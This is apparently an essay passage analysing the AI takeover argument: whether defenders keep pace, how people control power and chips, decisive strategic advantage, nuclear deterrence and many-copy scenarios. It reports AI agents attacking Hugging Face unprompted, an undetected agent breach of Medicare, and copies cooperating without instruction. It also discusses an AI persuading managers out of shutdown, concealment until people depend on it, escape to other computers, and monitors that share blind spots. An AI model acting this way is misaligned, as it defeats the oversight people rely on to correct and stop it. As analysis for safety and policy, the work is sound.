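How well defenders can keep up depends on the task. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defense to keep pace with each other in mainly digital fields, because AI can speed up both. A defender's AI system can look for the same flaws as an attacker's, write a fix, and copy it to millions of machines. The defender may have an advantage, since it can examine its own code before an attacker sees it.

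Biology is much less favorable to defenders. AI might speed up the design of both a dangerous virus and a vaccine against it, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, transport it and give it to one person at a time. At the height of the Covid-19 campaign in 2021, health workers around the world gave about 40 million doses a day. At that rate, giving everyone on Earth one dose would take about 200 days. An outbreak that doubles every three days would grow about a thousandfold in the first 30 of those days.

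Masks, distancing and existing drugs could slow an outbreak while people wait for a vaccine. Countries could also build spare factories or stockpile protective equipment, but this takes years, so governments would have to start well before the threat appeared. Chan and colleagues add that the order of inventions matters, because AI that can help make biological weapons might arrive before adequate safeguards against its misuse.

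Human organizations can be slow even when the defense is digital. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, although Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier. Hospitals had put off installing it or were using software too old to receive it. AI could find and write such fixes in minutes, but somebody still has to check that a fix won't break the hospital's scanners. A large technology company would probably be able to keep pace with a very fast attacker long before an ordinary hospital could.

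### What people control

Institutions have legal authority and physical force, which intelligence doesn't supply. In June 2026, American export controls kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A court can also order a company to hand over its records, and police can enter a building if the company refuses. Governments can back the police with armies, which no AI company has.

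People also control the electricity and chips that AI systems need. A data center that uses as much power as a city depends on transmission lines that its owner usually doesn't control. A grid operator can cut the supply in moments, and backup generators often have fuel for only a day or two. Control of chip-making works much more slowly. A developer without new chips could not expand for long, but its existing chips would keep running for years, so control of electricity would matter far more in a crisis that lasted a week.

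Chan and colleagues suggest that governments increase their oversight of data centers used for automated AI research and work out in advance with the operators how to pause a particular job. Pausing one job would be better than cutting power to a whole site, which might also run hospital records and payment systems.

However, an off switch doesn't help people who don't know they need it. OpenAI could have turned its agents off at any time between May and July. Staff also have to know where every copy is running. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the model family behind most of the attack, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version. The company had overlooked this version on its own computers, even though the model wasn't hiding.

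A system that escaped to other people's computers would be harder to switch off, because no single operator could reach every copy. Chan and colleagues worry about persistent networks of such systems. But large amounts of computing power are hard to hide. One server with eight AI chips uses about as much electricity as a few homes, and the millions of artificial researchers described earlier would need large data centers, whose owners would notice the load and expect payment. An escaped system would have to stay small or risk being found.

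### How people could lose their hold

Dependence on AI systems could make shutting them down too disruptive. If they ran a country's power grid, banks and hospitals, turning them off could cause an immediate, visible disaster to prevent one that was only suspected, so officials would probably hesitate. A system wouldn't need a clever plan to reach this position, because customers would adopt whatever worked best.

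Dependence on AI could also weaken the check on power that comes from rulers needing people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow had the defense minister and the head of the KGB on their side, but commanders of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Robots and software might not refuse such an order. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people.

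A system could also try to persuade the few people able to stop it. Its chance of success depends on the rules they follow as well as on its skill. Suppose a system has a one in five chance of talking each of five managers out of a shutdown, and each decides independently. If any one of them can order the shutdown alone, the system has to persuade all five, and its chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. If all five have to agree to the shutdown, it needs to persuade only one, and its chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Companies tend to dislike letting one person stop everything, because this also leads to more unnecessary shutdowns.

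Concealment is probably the most serious problem for defenders, because no other step in a response can begin until somebody notices that something is wrong. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for up to 55 days, even though nobody has reported that the agent tried to hide it. A system could also behave well for years and act against people only once they depended on it, when noticing might no longer be enough.

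O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued against such worries in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* on the grounds that people still played a central role in AI's most impressive achievements. That is no longer a safe assumption about what agents do, since nobody told the July agents to attack Hugging Face. People do still play a central role in setting the conditions agents work in. OpenAI's staff chose to run the test, turned off some of the safeguards and resumed testing after the first warnings.

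### Institutions that use AI themselves

Institutions could also become faster by using AI, as AI companies already do. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it uses AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and Google as saying something similar about its programming and technical design. Other businesses can change quickly too. At the software company described earlier, automated reviewers took over much of the code checking in little more than a year.

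Governments started later but are also adopting AI. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Their reported uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. These figures count projects and don't measure how fast agencies respond.

AI is most useful for noticing and understanding problems, because both involve reading more than people have time to read. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of past runs. But a monitor that wrongly flags one run in a million would produce a thousand false alarms per billion runs, and somebody has to decide which alarms are real. If an AI system does that too, people have to trust its judgment. Chan and colleagues describe reliable AI oversight as an unsolved problem, and a monitor built from the same model as the agents it watches might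 share their blind spots.

Decisions are harder to automate because the law assigns them to particular people, and most voters would presumably want to keep it that way. But people can make some decisions in advance and leave a machine to apply them. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell several percent within minutes as automated traders sold to one another. A rule built into the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in an important contract for five seconds, faster than any committee could have met, and prices soon began to recover.

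Governments could write similar rules for AI, such as one that automatically pauses a training run when a model reaches the internet without permission. Such rules work best for dangers that somebody has foreseen. For unforeseen dangers, Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans and war games, which at least settle in advance who is in charge. An institution facing a new kind of attack would still need to work out what was happening, and its chances would depend heavily on whether its own AI was nearly as good as the attacker's.

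## When an advantage becomes decisive

The ninth premise is that a superintelligent system, or whoever directs it, would overcome every opponent it might face, including countries with nuclear weapons and opponents whose own AI is nearly as good. Only the strong conclusion needs this premise.

### What counts as decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination. An actor that used one might create what he calls a singleton. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading-group summary of his chapter on the subject, describes a singleton as a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

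A large lead can fall far short of a decisive advantage. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one that its spies had helped it build. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, considers the early Cold War a close parallel to being first with superintelligence. Some senior American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could strike back, but President Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths, saying there weren't enough bulldozers "to scrape the bodies off the streets". An attack might also have failed. A participant in Grace's discussion pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it.

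The power to destroy isn't enough either. A group with a virus that could kill most of humanity couldn't use it to govern the survivors. And a conqueror can win every battle without building an empire that lasts. Alexander the Great's empire broke up soon after he died.

Pimpale proposes a definition that is easier to test. An actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to improve, and if it might plausibly be willing to do so. The countries leading a strictly enforced international AI project might qualify, so a decisive advantage doesn't require a war. Because the definition includes willingness, a virus that killed 99 percent of people could give a terrorist group a decisive advantage but not a democracy, which would never use it. Including willingness makes sense for forecasting, but the ninth premise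 is about what an actor could do, so it is better to treat willingness separately here.

Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what the opponents have. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. Sixteen years later, both sides on the Western Front had such weapons, and neither could break through. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argues, in reply to Ernest Davis, that an AI system need not be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage over humanity. But the system would have to be much more capable if its opponents had AI too.

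### How a front-runner could pull away

Bostrom thought the outcome would depend mainly on the gap between the leading project and the next one. In the historical cases he looked at, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. Such a lead matters little when progress is slow. But if progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts growing rapidly shortly after the leader does could still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

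Bostrom also thought that a rival could watch the leader closely and still need months to change its approach. A participant in Grace's discussion objected that a government with good enough spies could simply run the leader's code. Another replied that the government might take a while to accept that its own method was losing, and that the code might not suit the government's computers.

Most criticism of this argument concerns its reliance on speed. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls a very rapid takeoff Bostrom's major argument for a decisive advantage. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do nearly everything human minds can do, a single quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. Rapid self-improvement is easiest to imagine if intelligence is a single quantity, because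 then there is only one thing to increase. But Bostrom's six superpowers would follow only from the first sense, a much broader set of abilities that might each need separate work.

Fodor is right that skill at one kind of thinking doesn't guarantee skill at others. A commenter replied that a system could improve several abilities at once, and developers already train the same model in programming, mathematics and writing. Fodor's objection makes a sudden leap in every ability less likely, but a lead in the abilities that matter for war might be enough for a decisive advantage.

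The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, doubted that any single insight would put one project far ahead. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference", and that getting many details right matters more. But his experience ended in the early 1990s, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did make a huge difference after Google researchers introduced it in 2017. They published it, and OpenAI used it to build the first GPT model within a year. The transformer's history supports Hanson's conclusion better than his own argument does, because it shows that even a very important insight can help other projects too.

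Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a section to Grace's summary, expects the same of AI. New technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling an invention to the world than by keeping it. If the group keeps it, the rest of the world does more research and overtakes the group. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same reasoning, a developer that spends $100 billion a year would need to become only about 100 times as productive.

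A commenter replied that the team wouldn't have to outproduce the whole economy, only the parts that could stop the team, such as armies. Christiano thought the most realistic danger was that different resources would suddenly become important. If AI research quickly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might have 90 percent of the resources that mattered. He considered this fairly unlikely, especially if other people anticipated it.

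### What a four-month lead is worth

*Against racing to AGI* objects that no single step in AI progress may be decisive. If AI improves through a long series of levels, a system at level 30 might defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A leader would then need a long lead as well as an excellent system. Pimpale adds that today's language models would probably take months or years to go from human level to far beyond it, which gives several projects time to advance together.

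Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay that even gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage, because a short lead is worth much more when progress is faster, as in Ord's example of the company three months behind. Suppose one country is four months ahead when its AI systems take over AI research, and its progress becomes ten times as fast. In the next four months it makes as much progress as it would have made in forty months at the old pace. How the gap changes depends on how much progress the rival makes in the same period.

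| What the rival does | Gap after four months, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Continues at the old pace | 40 |
| Works five times as fast from the start | 24 |
| Works ten times as fast after one month | 13 |
| Works ten times as fast from the start | 4 |

In the first row, the leader starts four months ahead and makes forty months of progress while the rival makes four. In the last row, the leader is still four months of progress ahead, but the rival can make that much progress in 12 days. Kokotajlo's reply therefore works only if the leader can keep the acceleration to itself for a while. If it sells access to its best models, as AI companies normally do, customers in other countries will speed up too.

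Even the full forty months might not be decisive. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about forty months before the models of July 2026. A country with the newer models would have better programmers and hackers, but probably couldn't conquer a nuclear-armed country that had only GPT-4. Forty months of progress might matter much more at a higher level of ability, if it included the invention of a new kind of weapon.

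The leader would then have to build the weapon. Suppose it needs two years to produce enough, and a rival gets the design four months later and builds at the same speed. The leader would be the only one with a full arsenal for just four months, and its opponents would have had most of two years to notice the factories. *Against racing to AGI* cites research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think countries are unlikely to turn AI quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. A weapon that consists only of software would avoid most of this delay, which is one reason so many accounts of an AI takeover involve hacking.

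### How quickly rivals catch up

The diffusion lag is the time rivals take to match a capability the leader already has. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models overall. In early 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. If these figures measured the lag between states, the four-month lead in the example would be fairly realistic.

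These estimates of the lag could be too high or too low. Epoch AI compared released models, but developers also have unreleased ones, and a government in a serious race would probably keep its best models secret. Some developers of open models also train them on the answers of leading models, so the lag would probably grow if the leaders stopped selling access. On the other hand, a state could shorten the lag by stealing models it can't reproduce. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run or whether its army has learned to use them.

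*Against racing to AGI* considers theft a major obstacle to a long lead. A thief with the leader's model files would immediately have its latest system, however large its lead. The paper describes five levels of security, the highest of which would protect a company against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months of hurried work would be very unlikely to get them to level four.

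But a country that stole a model's files would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many copies, and it would need skilled people to improve the model further. Theft would also become harder if the leader's AI systems found and fixed the flaws that spies use. A leader with much more computing power could therefore stay ahead after a theft, though by less than before.

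Catching up might also be easier than leading. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader needs more of both for each advance than its followers do. Better training methods might not have diminishing returns. If AI systems kept finding them and the leader kept them secret, its lead could grow.

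### Nuclear weapons as the hardest test

A country that can't win a war may still be able to do its enemy more harm than victory is worth. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, in which a country that has suffered a nuclear attack retaliates with its remaining weapons. According to Pimpale, this works only if the country's leaders are able and willing to order the strike, enough weapons survive to carry it out, and the damage matters to the attacker. Any actor hoping to dominate nuclear powers has to remove at least one of these conditions for every country that might retaliate.

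The most direct way is to destroy the weapons before anyone can launch them. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which countries rely on because they are hard to locate. AI could help to search satellite images and underwater microphone recordings. But radio waves and light don't travel far through seawater, so even a brilliant analyst might not have the data to find a quiet submarine.

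An attacker that finds a mobile launcher still has to hit it, and the launcher can move while the missile is in flight. If it can drive at 50 kilometers an hour and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could by then be anywhere in an area of about 2,000 square kilometers. A warhead that destroys everything within five kilometers covers less than 80 square kilometers, so the attacker would need about 25 warheads for each launcher, or a way to track the launcher and steer the missile during the flight. With a flight time of ten minutes, three warheads would be enough. A launcher that has to stay on roads is easier to hit.

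The attack also has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 300 missiles on separate launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none do is only 5 percent.

Missile defense could intercept some of the surviving missiles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If these stopped nine out of ten of the surviving missiles, there would still be a 26 percent chance that at least one got through, and few governments would accept those odds. The calculation assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others. This may understate the chance of complete success, because a new way of tracking launchers might find all of them or none.

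An attacker might not need to find an enemy's weapons if it could disable the systems used to command them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers it possible that the first country with superintelligence would gain a weapon that gets past cyber defenses and does this. A missile crew that never receives an order might never fire. But British submarines already carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. Other countries could adopt similar arrangements if they feared for their command systems, though this would raise the risk of launching by mistake.

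The political scientist James Fearon makes the best-known case that deterrence would survive. His essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published with the RAND Corporation, argues that artificial general intelligence would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures to the methods described above. Defenders can use decoys, move their launchers more often, or build more missiles, and many such measures cost much less than the systems needed to defeat them. The defender's own AI could also help. Fearon is more worried that AI could give many more people access to weapons of mass destruction and undermine social cohesion.

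His argument is strongest for large arsenals and for defenders who have time to react. Britain normally keeps only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, so an attacker that found it and struck the bases at the same time could destroy the whole force. Countermeasures also help only against a danger that the defender knows about. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use from those that work only while they stay secret, and a way of tracking submarines is probably the second kind. The leader couldn't threaten to use it, because a warning would give the other side a reason to change how its submarines operate. The leader would have to attack without warning, using a method it had never tried in war.

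Fearon also doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and cite a comparison with gorillas trying to imagine how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason not to rule out a method nobody has thought of, but it gives no reason to expect one, and the strong conclusion requires that one exist.

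Deterrence might work less well against an AI system acting alone. It would have no cities to protect, and its opponents would have to locate its copies before they could retaliate. It would still need electricity and chips, which missiles can destroy, but it might be using data centers that belong to the countries it was attacking. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. A system with other goals might accept an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, a gamble that people would probably decline.

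AI can also weaken deterrence, making nuclear war more likely, without giving anyone control of the world. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a country's leaders might be quicker to launch their weapons if they merely believed that a rival could find those weapons. Swarms of small drones could cause enormous damage while leaving it unclear whether a nuclear response was justified, and one side might decide that it was. Faster military decisions would leave less time to discover a mistake.

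### Sabotage before the lead is complete

Rivals that expected to lose everything could act before the leader was ready. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this could produce a new kind of deterrence, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. No state would try to build a superintelligence if every state understood that others would probably sabotage the project secretly, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers.

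The idea requires rivals to believe that the leader's success would be disastrous for them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* states this as the premise that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence. Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. A government that expected only slower economic growth would have much less reason to risk a war.

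Sabotage has delayed weapons programs more often than it has ended them. The Stuxnet computer virus, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into a secret program. *Against racing to AGI* argues that, for similar reasons, sabotage is more likely to delay AI development than to stop it. Bombs can destroy a data center, but chips and training methods would keep improving elsewhere, so developers may eventually not need such large sites. Countries might also start hiding their projects, and a rival could then bomb the wrong building.

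A delay could still prevent a decisive advantage. A leader that is four months ahead loses its lead if an attack sets it back six months. But the attack would have to come at the right time, and the rival might not know when that is. Better defenses could also rule out the milder options, hacking and secret sabotage, which would leave missiles as the only threat. *Against racing to AGI* points out that even countries at war have rarely done severe, well-targeted damage through hacking.

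Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might do so again if a rival were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race could make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous.

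Governments' beliefs about a decisive advantage can therefore matter as much as whether one is possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where winning brings no benefit, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A decision to race carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the two states are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. A smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. The model doesn't estimate how large that advantage would be, but it shows how an exaggerated belief that the winner would dominate the world could lead states to race without good reason.

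The winner of such a race might be an AI system rather than a state. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a state has a decisive advantage only if it keeps control of its AI, and that an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. This is a strong objection to racing, but not to the ninth premise, because the AI system might have the advantage instead.

### Many systems instead of one

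The argument so far has assumed one system far more intelligent than anyone else. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that the computing power needed to train the first such system could afterwards run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies could earn or steal money, find human allies, and set up somewhere that people couldn't easily reach. From there they could build more computers and eventually robots and weapons.

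Karnofsky's number is perhaps fifty times Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million digital workers for one company in 2025. Even 7 million is more than three times the number of active soldiers in China, which has the world's largest army. Unlike soldiers, though, digital workers would need machines or people to hold a bridge for them. Karnofsky's argument therefore doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but it depends more on resources and on staying hidden long enough to gather them.

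A decisive advantage also requires the copies of an AI system to act together. Grace points out that AI systems could have more total ability than all of humanity without any of them having a decisive advantage, because different people and organizations would control them. Hospitals and banks, for example, would each use their systems for their own purposes. This is the usual result when a technology spreads. The world's computers together do far more arithmetic than its people, but they aren't used for a common purpose.

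Copies of one model might find it easier to work together, since they would probably have similar goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the price-fixing agents in Andon Labs' simulations cooperated without being asked, and a plan to take power would depend on the same ability.

AI systems can also check one another, as OpenAI's monitoring model did in September. Karnofsky himself has listed such checks among the main hopes for keeping AI safe. These checks work best when the monitor gains nothing from helping the system it watches and doesn't share its blind spots. Systems from two rival countries might meet both conditions, while several copies of one company's model might meet neither.

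A balance between AI systems would protect people only if some of the systems were on their side. Medieval kings kept one another in check for centuries, but this did little to protect the peasants. *Against racing to AGI* describes how people could lose control even if every system obeyed its owner. Companies and governments that gave more decisions to AI would do better than those that didn't, so each would give up a little more control to keep up with its competitors. In the end, people might no longer be able to direct their own economies or armies, even though no single system or country had ever gained a decisive advantage.
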